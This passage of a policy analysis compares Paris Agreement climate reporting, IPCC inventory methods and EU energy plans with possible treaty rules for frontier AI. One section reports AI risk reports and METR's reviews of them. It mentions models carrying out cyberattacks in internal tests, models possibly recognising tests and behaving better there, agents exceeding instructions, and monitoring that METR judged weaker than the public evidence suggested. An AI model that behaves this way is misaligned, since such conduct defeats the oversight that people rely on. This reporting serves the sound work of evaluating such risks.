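Twenty of the 79 Parties left out the structured summary or submitted it with every cell blank. The secretariat then searched the text of their reports for the figures. It reached a verdict on all but 11 of the 79 Parties, so at least nine of the 20 must have provided usable information elsewhere. An empty table therefore did not always mean that a government was hiding something. Some officials may have had the numbers but lacked the time or training to enter them.

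### What practitioners said

*Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), by the German government's development agency GIZ, summarises a meeting in Bangkok of about 80 people from 37 countries and various organisations who work on these reports. One comment was that "the process is richer than the result". Participants described closer cooperation between institutions, new sources of data and new legal duties to supply it. Many developing countries had published a comprehensive inventory document for the first time, and several Parties had made their first emissions forecasts.

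More than 20 Parties likewise told the UNFCCC that the reporting work had strengthened climate governance at home, for example by improving coordination between institutions and tracking of their NDCs. Content rules could have this domestic effect, and there is more direct evidence for it than for any effect on ambition. The evidence comes mostly from officials who prepare the reports and want funding to continue, but their accounts are specific and they were just as frank about the problems.

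The main problem was the amount of work. Many governments relied on a few trained people and lost knowledge whenever one of them left. Many also relied heavily on foreign consultants to compile inventories and model future emissions. This undercuts some of the benefit, because a ministry that hires a consultant to build its inventory may have to hire one again two years later. Some governments underestimated how long the tables would take. The names of emission categories in the IPCC's inventory software did not always match those in the UN's reporting tools, and frequent updates to the tools caused further problems. Participants in Bangkok asked for a compatible spreadsheet that they could fill in offline. One group of countries complained that the system was designed mainly for larger emitters and was therefore inefficient for small islands.

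Only 23 of the 56 Commonwealth members reported on time. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, gave Commonwealth countries about $14.9 million to prepare their reports, but the Commonwealth Secretariat found that payments were often late and were too small for the poorest countries and small islands. Planning also mattered. Mauritius finished its report despite having only five months, while poor coordination between institutions delayed Grenada's.

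Some complaints in Bangkok were about the rules themselves. A country can have two NDCs at once, one for 2030 and one for 2035, and participants were unsure which one a report should track. They also wanted guidance on changing indicators between reports, which matters because a government may be tempted to drop an indicator that is going the wrong way. Parties are due to review the transparency guidelines by 2028 and could settle both points then.

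### What expert reviewers may check

Under the Katowice transparency guidelines, a team of international experts reviews each report and checks whether the information follows the reporting rules. The team also considers how the Party is implementing its NDC and what support it has provided. It identifies areas for improvement and helps developing countries work out what training and other assistance they need.

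The guidelines forbid reviewers to make political judgements or to assess whether an NDC, the Party's description of it, its indicators or the Party's domestic policies are adequate or appropriate. If the imaginary government left out its latest figure for emissions per unit of output, the team could ask for it. The team could not object that the pledge lets emissions rise, or that total emissions would be a better indicator. These limits probably helped make outside review acceptable to governments that object even to comparing NDCs, such as China's.

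Reviewers have had many reporting gaps to work on within these limits. The UNFCCC says many developing countries acknowledged that their inventories left out some gases or categories, especially in industry and land use, and that they often lacked forecasts or estimates of what their policies had achieved. One Party told the UNFCCC that it would use the results of its review to improve its forecasts and its tracking of climate policies.

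The Bangkok participants thought that reviews could improve reports, but they had many complaints about the first reviews. They said that reviewers sent too many questions and allowed too little time for answers, and that some did not know the guidelines well. Countries that wrote their reports in another UN language still had to go through the review in English. Participants suggested that the secretariat advise reviewers on what is "good enough", so that they would concentrate on the issues that matter.

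The reviews are also running late. EnviroNews Nigeria reported around the start of 2026 that the secretariat would draw lessons from the first 50 reviews. By November the number of reviews had reached 112, leaving 28 reports unreviewed weeks before the second reports were due. The Commonwealth Secretariat blames a shortage of money and trained reviewers. In May 2026 it supported a pilot in Kigali that brought together reviews for several of Africa's least developed countries, and found that this cut costs.

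Each Party also answers questions from other governments, in writing and at a meeting. One Bangkok participant called this one of the best sessions at the UN's mid-year climate talks because it deals with implementation. Others said it repeated the reviewers' technical questions and could come so late that a country was already writing its next report.

### Are the pledges comparable now?

The tables have made emissions much easier to compare, but they have helped less with comparing pledges. The 79 Parties in the secretariat's assessment reported a total of 248 indicators. Sixty Parties chose one each, and the other 19 chose between 2 and 37, averaging about ten. The indicators include total net emissions, wind and solar capacity, the percentage of land under forest and the development of a hydrogen economy. The structured summary puts all of these in the same columns, but a reader still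 cannot tell whether a country halfway to its forest target has done more to limit climate change than one halfway to its solar target.

Some governments have also found it a burden to choose their own indicators. More than 20 Parties told the UNFCCC that a lack of standard indicators and data had made it difficult to track their own progress. A few noted that they had to consider the cost of collecting data before choosing an indicator. An optional list of indicators, with a method for each, would help these countries without forcing anyone to change a pledge.

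Readers can get around part of the problem by using the inventory tables, because a government must also report its emissions in tonnes, whatever indicator it chooses. Anyone can therefore see that the imaginary country now emits 864 million tonnes instead of 800 million. Outside analysts already use the reports for this kind of work. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026), for example, examines whether the largest economies are on track to meet their commitments.

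Inventories cover only past emissions, though, so a reader who wants to compare countries' promises for 2035 still has to convert each target into tonnes. Even comparing a country's target with its own inventory can be difficult. One group of Parties reported that their targets and inventories did not match because officials had used different methods and baseline data for each.

This workaround for the free choice of indicators depends on a common unit, which reports on frontier AI would lack. If each government reported only indicators it had chosen itself, readers would have no second set of figures for comparing states. A treaty would need to require every state to report at least a few of the same facts, alongside whatever indicators it preferred.

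## How can the same rules fit countries with less capacity?

Every country follows the same Paris reporting rules, but a developing country with limited capacity may relax twelve of them. If it does, it must say which rule it is relaxing, why, and when it expects to meet the full standard. Most developing countries used this flexibility in their first transparency reports, though in nearly half of cases they gave no date.

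### From two groups to one set of rules

The 1992 climate convention listed the industrialised countries in its Annex I and required them to submit an emissions inventory every year, while other countries reported less often and in less detail. The list has barely changed since, so rich countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) stayed in the group with lighter reporting duties, together with some of the poorest countries in the world.

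The Paris guidelines still reserve flexibility for developing countries, but a developing country now starts from the full rule and has to claim each exception separately.

Even the relaxed rules can be stricter than the old ones. Under the old system, a developing country's first update report could use an inventory up to four years old, according to a comparison by PATPA, a partnership that supports climate reporting. The limit is now two years, or three with flexibility. The guidelines also call on countries to maintain at least the frequency and quality of reporting they already owed under the convention, so they may not use flexibility to report less often or less well than that.

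### The conditions

UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (Katowice decision 18/CMA.1) allows flexibility only on specified provisions and only for developing countries that need it because of limited capacity. A country that uses this flexibility must clearly indicate the provision, briefly explain the capacity constraint and give its own estimate of when its capacity will improve.

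Expert reviewers cannot question the country's decision or consider whether it could have met the full rule. They also don't review its plans for better reporting, but they may discuss those plans with officials when working out what training the country needs.

This gives a government a reason to declare a gap that it might prefer to hide. If it leaves out a required gas without claiming flexibility, reviewers can recommend that it fill the gap. If it claims flexibility, they can't object, but it should give readers a reason and a date. Reviewers can presumably still point out if either is missing, since the guidelines protect only the decision to use flexibility and the judgment of capacity behind it. Practice may vary, though, and one Party asked for a manual so that review teams would treat flexibility consistently, according to the UNFCCC's 2026 synthesis of countries' experience.

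### What a country may relax

| Subject | Standard rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | All seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any of the other four that the country's pledge (NDC) or carbon trading covers or that it has reported before |
| Years in the inventory | Every year from 1990 | The NDC's reference year or period, and every year from 2020 |
| Latest year in the inventory | At most two years before submission | At most three years before |
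| Key categories (the sources that matter most) | Sources that together make up 95 per cent of emissions | 85 per cent |
| Sources small enough to leave out | Each below 0.05 per cent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower; together below 0.1 per cent | Each below 0.1 per cent or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower; together below 0.2 per cent |
| Uncertainty of the estimates | Numerical estimates and a discussion, for all sources | At least a discussion for key categories, where data for numerical estimates are lacking |
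| Plan for checking the inventory | Required | Encouraged |
| Carrying out general checks | Required | Encouraged |
| Effects of each policy on emissions | Required "to the extent possible" | Encouraged |
| Emissions forecasts | Required | Encouraged |
| Length of forecasts | At least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five | At least to the end of the NDC |
| Detail of forecasts | By sector and by gas, among other requirements | Less detailed method or coverage |

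These exceptions differ greatly in how much they let a country omit. If the imaginary country from earlier sections emits 800 million tonnes a year, the standard rule lets it leave out small sources that total less than 800,000 tonnes. Flexibility doubles that limit to 1.6 million tonnes, only 0.2 per cent of the country's emissions. But flexibility also means the country is encouraged rather than required to follow the rules on forecasts and policy effects and the two rules on checking, so it could publish no forecast at all.

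The threshold for key categories affects a country's workload more than its emissions total. Countries are supposed to use more accurate methods for these categories, so a shorter list lets a small team concentrate on fewer sources. The UAE reports that the lower threshold shortened its list "from 10 to 18 categories", presumably meaning from 18 to 10.

The flexibility to leave gases out of an inventory does not cover any gas the government has promised to cut, so readers can still check the promise.

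Developing countries can also get more flexibility during the review itself. For example, they can take three months instead of one to comment on the reviewers' draft, and can choose to have the reviewers work from a central location instead of visiting the country.

### The "FX" code

Parties agreed at Glasgow to mark these gaps with the code "FX". Under UNFCCC's *Guidance for operationalizing the modalities, procedures and guidelines* (2022), a country that enters the code must explain the exception in a box that accompanies the table. The country may hide a row or column that contains only "FX", but a reader can display it again.

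The older code "NE" means only that a government has not estimated a figure. "FX" also means that the government attributes the gap to limited capacity, so it must give an explanation and a date.

India's forecast table, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026), is informative despite its gaps. India gives figures for 2025 and 2030, when its NDC at the time ended, and enters "FX" for 2035 and 2040. It expects its emissions, excluding forests and other land use, to rise 40 per cent, from 3.4 billion tonnes in 2022 to 4.76 billion in 2030. The rows for individual gases contain only "FX", so the table doesn't show how much of the rise is methane.

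India justified the missing gases by citing paragraph 98 of the guidelines, which is not among the twelve flexibility provisions in the compilation. Paragraph 102 does allow less detailed forecasts, so India was probably entitled to the exception and cited the wrong rule.

### Least developed countries and small islands

Least developed countries and small island developing states have a separate and much broader right to submit the information in a transparency report "at their discretion". WRI's *Technical Details* traces this right to the 2015 decision that adopted the Paris Agreement. These countries don't have to name a rule, explain a constraint or set a date, so if one of them submits no report, readers can't tell whether it was unable to report or had other priorities.

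This right depends on membership of a group, as the old system did, and produces some of the same odd results. Singapore counts as a small island developing state, so it could have skipped the first report, though it submitted one. Pakistan is far poorer but did not have that option. A group is still simpler to administer than a test of capacity, and an AI treaty could use one to give lighter duties to states without frontier developers, but membership has to match the reason for the lighter duty.

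### How countries used flexibility

Of the 66 developing countries in the UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis of the first reports, 47 used at least one of the twelve provisions. The total doesn't show whether the other 19 met the full standard or left gaps without declaring them.

Countries most often blamed institutional and technical limits and a lack of good data, but they also mentioned shortages of money, staff and time. The data often exist, but the climate ministry cannot get them. Some countries told the UNFCCC that they had weak or no legal requirements for other ministries and agencies to supply data regularly, and companies could be reluctant to share commercially sensitive figures. Many countries had little ability to forecast emissions outside the energy sector.

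The UNFCCC's 2026 compilation, by its Consultative Group of Experts, gives examples from eight countries. Most of the eight used several provisions, and Azerbaijan claimed ten of the twelve. The table shows one exception for each:

| Country | What it left out or relaxed | Main reason | When it expects to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | Used the 85 per cent threshold for key categories | Poor data and few analytical resources | 2030 |
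| Brazil | Nitrogen trifluoride | No data on a new and small industry | 2028 |
| India | All inventory years except 2005 and 2020 to 2022 | Missing data and limited funds | In 10 years |
| Kenya | Forecasts | No capacity to produce them | 2028, with adequate support |
| Lebanon | Forecasts | Too little time and capacity | 2026 |
| Philippines | Numerical estimates of uncertainty | Limited expertise and resources | 2028, depending on training and resources |
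| South Africa | Inventory years from 1990 to 1999 | Data from the apartheid period are hard to obtain | 2028 |
| UAE | Forecasts | Limited capacity and problems with methods | "Under assessment" |

All eight countries relaxed at least one rule on forecasts, and seven relaxed the rule on estimating what policies achieve. This makes sense, since both tasks require officials to model something they can't directly observe. But the experts chose these countries as illustrations, and others may use flexibility differently. PATPA's *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026) describes a workshop where most participating countries had used flexibility for their inventories, several for forecasts and only two for policy effects.

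The South African case shows how specific an explanation can be. Under apartheid, data on major sources of emissions were not readily available, and the law restricted access to some of them. The country's inventory team is now compiling figures for the 1990s. The UAE says its time series is incomplete because three different government bodies have been responsible for its inventory over the years, and the earlier files are hard to trace. So a rich country can lack administrative capacity too, though it has less excuse for being slow to build it.

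The declarations are weakest on dates. In nearly half of the instances in the 2025 synthesis, countries did not say when they would improve, although the guidelines require it. When they did, they most often named 2025 or the second report, due on 31 December 2026. Only a few gave later dates, so many of the promised improvements are due within weeks.

### A temporary exception or a permanent one?

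Brazil's treatment of nitrogen trifluoride shows how declaring an exception can make it easier to scrutinize. The government gave no real reason for omitting the gas from its 2020 pledge. In its transparency report, however, it says that it lacks data and plans to spend two years collecting them with the institutions responsible for the sources. Critics can now examine that reason and check whether Brazil meets its deadline.

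Flexibility has also made it easier for countries to take part. Participants at the Bangkok meeting summarised by GIZ said it had allowed developing countries to prepare a complete report despite limited capacity. One Party told the UNFCCC that it aimed to rely less on flexibility over time.

The argument against these exceptions is that nothing forces them to end. The guidelines set no maximum period, and a country that misses its date can choose another. Of the UAE's six exceptions, the time frame for four is still "under assessment", and the other two should end in three to four reporting cycles, or six to eight years. India wants ten more years for three of its five exceptions.

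One of India's explanations also shows a drawback of the ban on questioning exceptions. India justifies the lower threshold for key categories by saying it can't afford the studies needed to estimate road transport emissions more accurately. But road transport is its second-largest source and would be a key category under either threshold. The lack of money may well explain why India uses a basic method, but it doesn't explain why India needs this exception. Official reviewers are not allowed to point this out, though outside critics can.

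Some delays are not the country's fault. The treaty promises developing countries support for reporting, and Kenya and the Philippines made their dates depend on receiving it. India says that late payments from the Global Environment Facility left it less than two years to prepare its first report. If the money doesn't arrive, a missed deadline reflects the donors' performance as much as that of the government that set it.

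A permanent exception may also mean that the standard is wrong. Reconstructing emissions from 1990 can take a lot of work, and the result may be of little use to a small country that never kept the records and measures its target from a later year. Some participants in Bangkok suggested moving the starting year to 2000 or 2005, or requiring only the most recent 20 years. Either change would let many countries meet the full rule without claiming an exception. It would also shorten the record for countries that have the earlier data, unless they had to keep reporting from 1990.

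So far, flexibility has done more to reveal gaps than to get countries to commit to closing them. Parties could improve this when they review the guidelines, by 2028, without letting reviewers judge any country's capacity. The reporting software could reject an "FX" entry that has no date. A country that extends an exception could be required to show its previous date beside the new one and explain the delay. Even these modest changes could be contentious. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) examines how Parties can update the guidelines without reopening sensitive areas of negotiation, and flexibility is likely to be one of those areas.

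Funding might help countries with less capacity more than new wording would. UNFCCC's *Progress, best practices and remaining challenges related to implementing Article 13* (2025) describes a proposal for donors to provide larger packages of support in stages, with each payment tied to a milestone in a country's own plan. The improvement dates that countries set under flexibility could serve as those milestones. A government would then have a financial reason to set a realistic date and keep to it, and donors would have to pay for the capacity they expect.

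## Can a treaty fix the method of assessment without fixing the result?

A treaty can fix the method without fixing the result for greenhouse gases. Every Party to the Paris Agreement must calculate its emissions with methods from the same guidebook, which sets no limit on the total. Frontier AI has no such guidebook yet. In the best-documented reviews so far, an outside evaluator agreed with a company that the risk was low but thought the company had not shown it.

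### One guidebook for every country

The guidebook is the *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*. An IPCC task force chose the authors from experts nominated by governments and international organisations. Other experts and governments commented on the drafts, and the panel's member governments then accepted the final text.

Acceptance made the guidelines a scientific reference but did not oblige anyone to use them. In 2013 the UNFCCC decided that, from 2015, the industrialised countries in Annex I had to follow common inventory rules based on the guidelines, provided that the new reporting software was ready in time. The Katowice transparency guidelines then extended this requirement to all Parties, whose first reports were due at the end of 2024, when the methods were 18 years old.

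Under the Katowice text, Parties must also use any later version of the IPCC guidelines that the CMA agrees on. A new edition therefore changes countries' obligations only if the CMA agrees to it. Because scientists write the guidelines, diplomats do not have to work out methods themselves, such as how to estimate methane from cattle.

### From two million cattle to a figure in tonnes

The guidelines usually offer three levels of method, called tiers. Suppose a country has 2 million cattle, which produce methane as they digest their feed. At tier 1, officials multiply the number of animals by a default factor from the guidelines. If the factor is 60 kilograms of methane per animal per year (an illustrative figure), the herd emits 120,000 tonnes a year. Officials then multiply by 28, methane's warming effect over 100 years relative to carbon dioxide according to the IPCC's fifth assessment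 report, to get 3.36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The only national figure in this calculation is the number of cattle. The higher tiers need much more:

| Tier | What officials do | Invented factor (kg of methane per animal) | Result (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use a default factor | 60 | 3.36 |
| 2 | Work out a national factor from the animals' weight, feed and milk yield | 52 | 2.91 |
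| 3 | Use a detailed national model or measurements, for example by breed, diet and season | 54 | 3.02 |

A higher tier is more accurate, and its reported figure can also reflect good policy. If the government pays farmers to switch to feed that produces less methane, the tier 1 total stays the same because the default factor does not change. At tier 1, a country can reduce its reported figure only by keeping fewer cattle.

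Officials use decision trees in the guidelines to find the recommended tier, which depends on how important the source is and what data exist. The UNFCCC text says each Party "should make every effort" to use the recommended tier for its key categories. A Party that lacks the resources may use tier 1 instead, but it must document why and should give that source priority for improvement. This fallback is open to any Party and is separate from the twelve flexibility provisions for developing countries.

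A Party may also use its own method if the method reflects its circumstances better and is consistent with the guidelines. It must then explain the method, data and factors it chose. This leaves a Party some room to choose a method for the result it gives. In the table, moving from tier 1 to tier 2 lowers the herd's estimated emissions by 13 per cent without any change on the farms. But expert reviewers can check the explanation, and the rules on consistency over time are meant to stop a government from applying the new factor only to recent years.

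Parties should also check their estimate of carbon dioxide from burning fuel against a simpler calculation based on the country's total fuel supply. If the two differ by, say, 5 million tonnes, officials have to explain the difference.

### What made the mandate possible

Parties could agree on a common method partly because they already had a common unit. That unit depends on a choice of time period. Measured over 20 years instead of 100, methane's warming factor is about 84, and the same herd would account for 10 million tonnes. Scientists can calculate both factors but cannot say which period a treaty ought to use. Parties chose 100 years and also allowed governments to report other measures.

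The Katowice negotiators also knew roughly what compiling an inventory involved and where it went wrong. The IPCC had published its first inventory guidelines in the mid-1990s, and industrialised countries had by then been compiling yearly inventories for two decades.

The technical work also took place outside the negotiations. The IPCC's inventory experts settled the default emission factors for cattle years before anyone wrote a Paris pledge, so nobody could easily adjust a factor to suit a particular target. The IPCC is still not independent of governments, which nominate its authors and accept its reports.

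Tier 1 may have mattered most for getting every country to accept the duty. A rule that required national models would have shut out many governments or produced a long list of exemptions. Under Tier 1, a small ministry can comply by applying default factors to a livestock census.

### How far AI risk assessment has come

A separate scientific body is the condition that frontier AI comes closest to meeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, has contributors from universities, research groups and think tanks in many countries, and its secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers manage them. One of its main warnings is that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The report resembles the IPCC's assessments of climate science.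 Nobody has yet produced an AI equivalent of the IPCC's inventory guidelines, which set out the calculations officials should do.

An international network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024, has begun the practical work by running several joint tests. In one from July 2025, institutes tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks in several languages. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to rate the models. This is a sensible start, but it shows that the work is still at an early stage.

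Standards so far deal mostly with process. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, commits companies that sign it to identify severe risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to regulators. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but doesn't fix one set of tests for everyone. Developers and the institutes that test their models now broadly agree on these steps, but not on which tests to use, how to turn test results into an estimate of risk, or how much risk is too much.

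The lack of a unit shows in how companies report risk. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, publishes a risk report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of one kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

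Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses evidence that an expert can weigh to reach a judgement, but that nobody can add up as officials add up methane and carbon dioxide. Its June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) lists open-ended challenge tasks, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, public information about how AI performs in the real world, and "noteworthy absences of evidence". The report also charts incidents by how far an agent exceeded the user's instructions and how deceptive it was.

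In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and one by METR. They described their assessment as practice for possible future obligations. The custom of publishing such a report with an outside review is therefore little more than a year old, and there has been little time to gain experience.

### A review that agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

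One part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways its argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere.

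METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). METR's best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

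The reason for a low risk rating matters because capabilities are growing. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because today's models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating will no longer hold as models improve. Under a treaty that required only a rating, the company and the reviewer would both report "low", and readers would not learn that they disagreed about the reason.

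METR (2026) had found a similar problem when it reviewed the previous report in May 2026. In that report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

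METR was in effect doing a cross-check, as officials do with fuel. The officials can calculate the difference between their two estimates in tonnes, but METR could say only that other evidence supported the same conclusion.

Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects that self-improving AI could start to become a problem once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. In August the company judged that it had not reached that point, though with less confidence than it would have liked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold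 for automated research since its previous report, so readers could not directly compare the two reports.

These reviews also show how much a verdict depends on access. For the October review, METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the November work, METR saw much more but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence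 missing. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

### Three ways to write the rule

A treaty on frontier AI would bind states, which would then have to require assessments from the developers in their jurisdiction. It could prescribe the method in three ways:

| Option | What the treaty would fix | Would it have exposed the weaknesses METR found? |
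|---|---|---|
| Fixed metric | One test and one unit for every model | No. A test score does not show whether safeguards work. |
| Fixed sequence of steps | The questions every assessment must answer | In part. Anthropic already set out its claims and limitations, which helped METR see where the argument was weak. |
| Free choice with disclosure | Only a duty to publish the method and the evidence | In part. Some of the telling evidence was not public. |

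A fixed metric would be the closest copy of the climate rule. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that a model can complete about half the time. Governments would like the simplicity of a single number in hours. But in January, one of the metric's main creators warned that many people overstate its precision (METR 2026). They often assume, wrongly, that it measures how long an AI can work independently.

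*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a recent reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error of a plausible size could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

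Suppose a treaty imposed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 120 hours, and a model scored 100 hours. If the testers also counted failed attempts, it would score between 128 and 147 hours, over the limit. With the larger error, its true horizon could be from 43 to 230 hours. The metric may therefore be good enough for reporting a trend, but it is a poor basis for a legal threshold.

It would also go out of date quickly, because AI capabilities change much faster than a cow's digestion. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure, so a set of tasks that was hard when negotiations began could be too easy by the time the treaty entered into force. Time horizons also measure how capable a model is rather than how dangerous it is, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well their developers had secured them.

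Free choice with disclosure avoids these problems, and Paris already uses it for pledges that the IPCC's methods do not cover. It suits a young field because developers can adopt better tests as soon as researchers invent them. But each developer would probably choose the tests on which it does well, as many governments chose flattering indicators to show that their pledges were fair. Disclosure also works badly when the most useful evidence is commercially sensitive, as it was in METR's November assessment.

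A fixed sequence of steps looks like the best starting point. Each developer would have to name the models it assessed, including those used only internally, and the harms it considered. It would then state how much of its conclusion depends on the models' limits and how much on safeguards, and what evidence would change that conclusion. Developers could still choose their own tests and reach their own conclusions, but they could no longer rate a risk "low" without stating what keeps it low.

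A developer could complete every required step and still argue badly. Anthropic's report is more structured than most treaties would require, and METR still found it inadequate. A treaty that prescribes the steps therefore also needs a reviewer who can see the unpublished evidence and may publish a verdict on both the argument and the rating. This goes further than the Paris reviews, which are not allowed to judge adequacy, and some governments would resist it. Governments would find it easier to accept if the reviewer judged only the developer's assessment and not the state's policy.

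The treaty could borrow the idea of tiers too. A state with no frontier developers could rely on evaluations published by another country's institute and name them in its report. A state with a small institute could repeat some of those tests in its own languages. Only states that host frontier developers would have to arrange a review with access to internal evidence, much as the Paris rules call for the most accurate methods for the largest sources. If a scientific body later agreed on better tests, the members could add them by decision, without renegotiating the treaty.

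## What happens when a mandatory template comes with outside review, as in the European Union?

European Union members write ten-year energy and climate plans to a binding template, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, comments on each draft before the government finishes it. In both rounds so far, governments promised more renewable energy in their final plans than in their drafts. The latest plans still miss the EU's 2030 targets, narrowly for emissions and renewables and by a wide margin for energy efficiency.

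### What the template requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999* (2018), known as the Governance Regulation, requires each state to submit a plan (Article 3). Annex I sets out the contents under five "dimensions": decarbonisation, energy efficiency, energy security, the internal energy market, and research, innovation and competitiveness. Each government gives its objectives and policies, a forecast based on existing policies, and the expected effects of its planned policies.

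Annex I also lists about 45 figures, from GDP and household size to the number of pigs, that governments must report if they used them in their analysis. Like the Katowice list, though, the template has a softening qualifier, "where applicable", in many of its entries.

Article 4 fixes the form of some pledges, a kind of requirement that the Paris Parties have not agreed on. Every state must express its renewables pledge as a share of its total energy consumption in 2030, so no government can offer a hydrogen strategy or a forest target instead. Each state still chooses the number, but it has less choice over emissions from transport, buildings, farming, waste and small industries, because a separate EU regulation sets a binding target for each country.

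The forecasts let readers check whether a country's policies match its targets. The Irish Times' *Ireland's energy and climate plan far from sufficient, EU Commission finds* (2025) reports that Ireland's plan projects a 25.4 per cent cut in those emissions by 2030, against a binding target of 42 per cent. The Commission also found that the plan put investment needs at 119 to 125 billion euros without explaining who would pay. The Regulation requires a general assessment of the sources of investment, so even a binding template does not guarantee that countries will give useful answers.

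### Comments on a draft

Governments had to submit their first drafts by the end of 2018 and their final plans a year later. Under Article 9(2), the Commission may make recommendations on a draft no later than six months before the final plan is due. The Commission may say that a pledge is too low or that a policy is missing, which the experts who review Paris reports may not do. Under Article 9(3), the state must take "due account" of the recommendations and publish its reasons for not addressing any recommendation or a substantial part of one.

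This duty to give reasons has a gap, because the article that governed the 2023 and 2024 updates to the plans refers to Article 9(2) but not to Article 9(3), which contains the duty. Article 34 has a similar duty, which requires a state to explain itself in its progress report the year after the recommendation. The Commission issued most of its recommendations on the updates in December 2023, so on a literal reading the explanation belonged in a 2024 report. But progress reports were due in 2023 and 2025, not 2024. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring the reasons in the final plan.

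Under Article 14(3), a state that updates its contribution on renewables or efficiency must keep it at least as ambitious as before.

### A benchmark for each country

Unlike the Paris Parties, EU governments agreed on a formula for dividing the work among themselves, at least for renewable energy (Annex II of the Regulation). Each state still sets its own pledge.

The formula starts from the state's binding renewables target for 2020 and adds its share of the increase in the EU's target, from 20 per cent for 2020 to what is now at least 42.5 per cent for 2030. Of these 22.5 percentage points, 30 per cent is the same for every country, 30 per cent depends on income per person, 30 per cent on the country's potential for renewables as estimated by an energy model, and 10 per cent on its electricity connections with other countries.

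For Bulgaria, the calculation looks roughly like this:

| Part of the formula | EU as a whole (percentage points) | Bulgaria (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2020 | 20 | 16 |
| Equal increase for every country | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Income per person | 6.75 | About 3 |
| Potential and electricity connections | 9 | About 7 |
| Benchmark for 2030 | 42.5 | 33 |

The figures of 16 and 33 come from the European Commission's *EU wide assessment of the draft updated National Energy and Climate Plans* (2023). The income estimate reflects Bulgaria's income per person, which was about half the EU average in the years the formula uses. The figure below it is the remainder.

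Bulgaria had not submitted its draft by the time of this assessment, but it had told the Commission it planned to reach 29.9 per cent. The Commission published that figure beside the benchmark of 33 and labelled the pledge "below". In its final plan, Bulgaria pledged 34.96 per cent, about two percentage points above the benchmark, according to the Commission's *EU-wide assessment of the final updated national energy and climate plans* (2025).

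A government can still pledge less than its benchmark. In the 2023 assessment, only seven of the 27 states met or exceeded theirs. Estonia planned to reach 65 per cent against a benchmark of 50, while France was at 33 against 44. But if the pledges together fall short of the EU target, the Commission must recommend that states with insufficient pledges raise them. Romania, for example, had offered 34 per cent against a benchmark of 41, and the Commission told it that its advice on renewables followed the formula.

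The benchmark makes it harder for a government to defend a weak pledge by choosing a flattering indicator, as many did in their first Paris pledges. A government can still cite special circumstances, but it has to say which ones it took into account. The formula is also debatable, since the weights are a political choice and another model might estimate a country's potential differently. But the EU's members and Parliament agreed on the formula before anyone knew what each country would pledge.

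### What follows from the number

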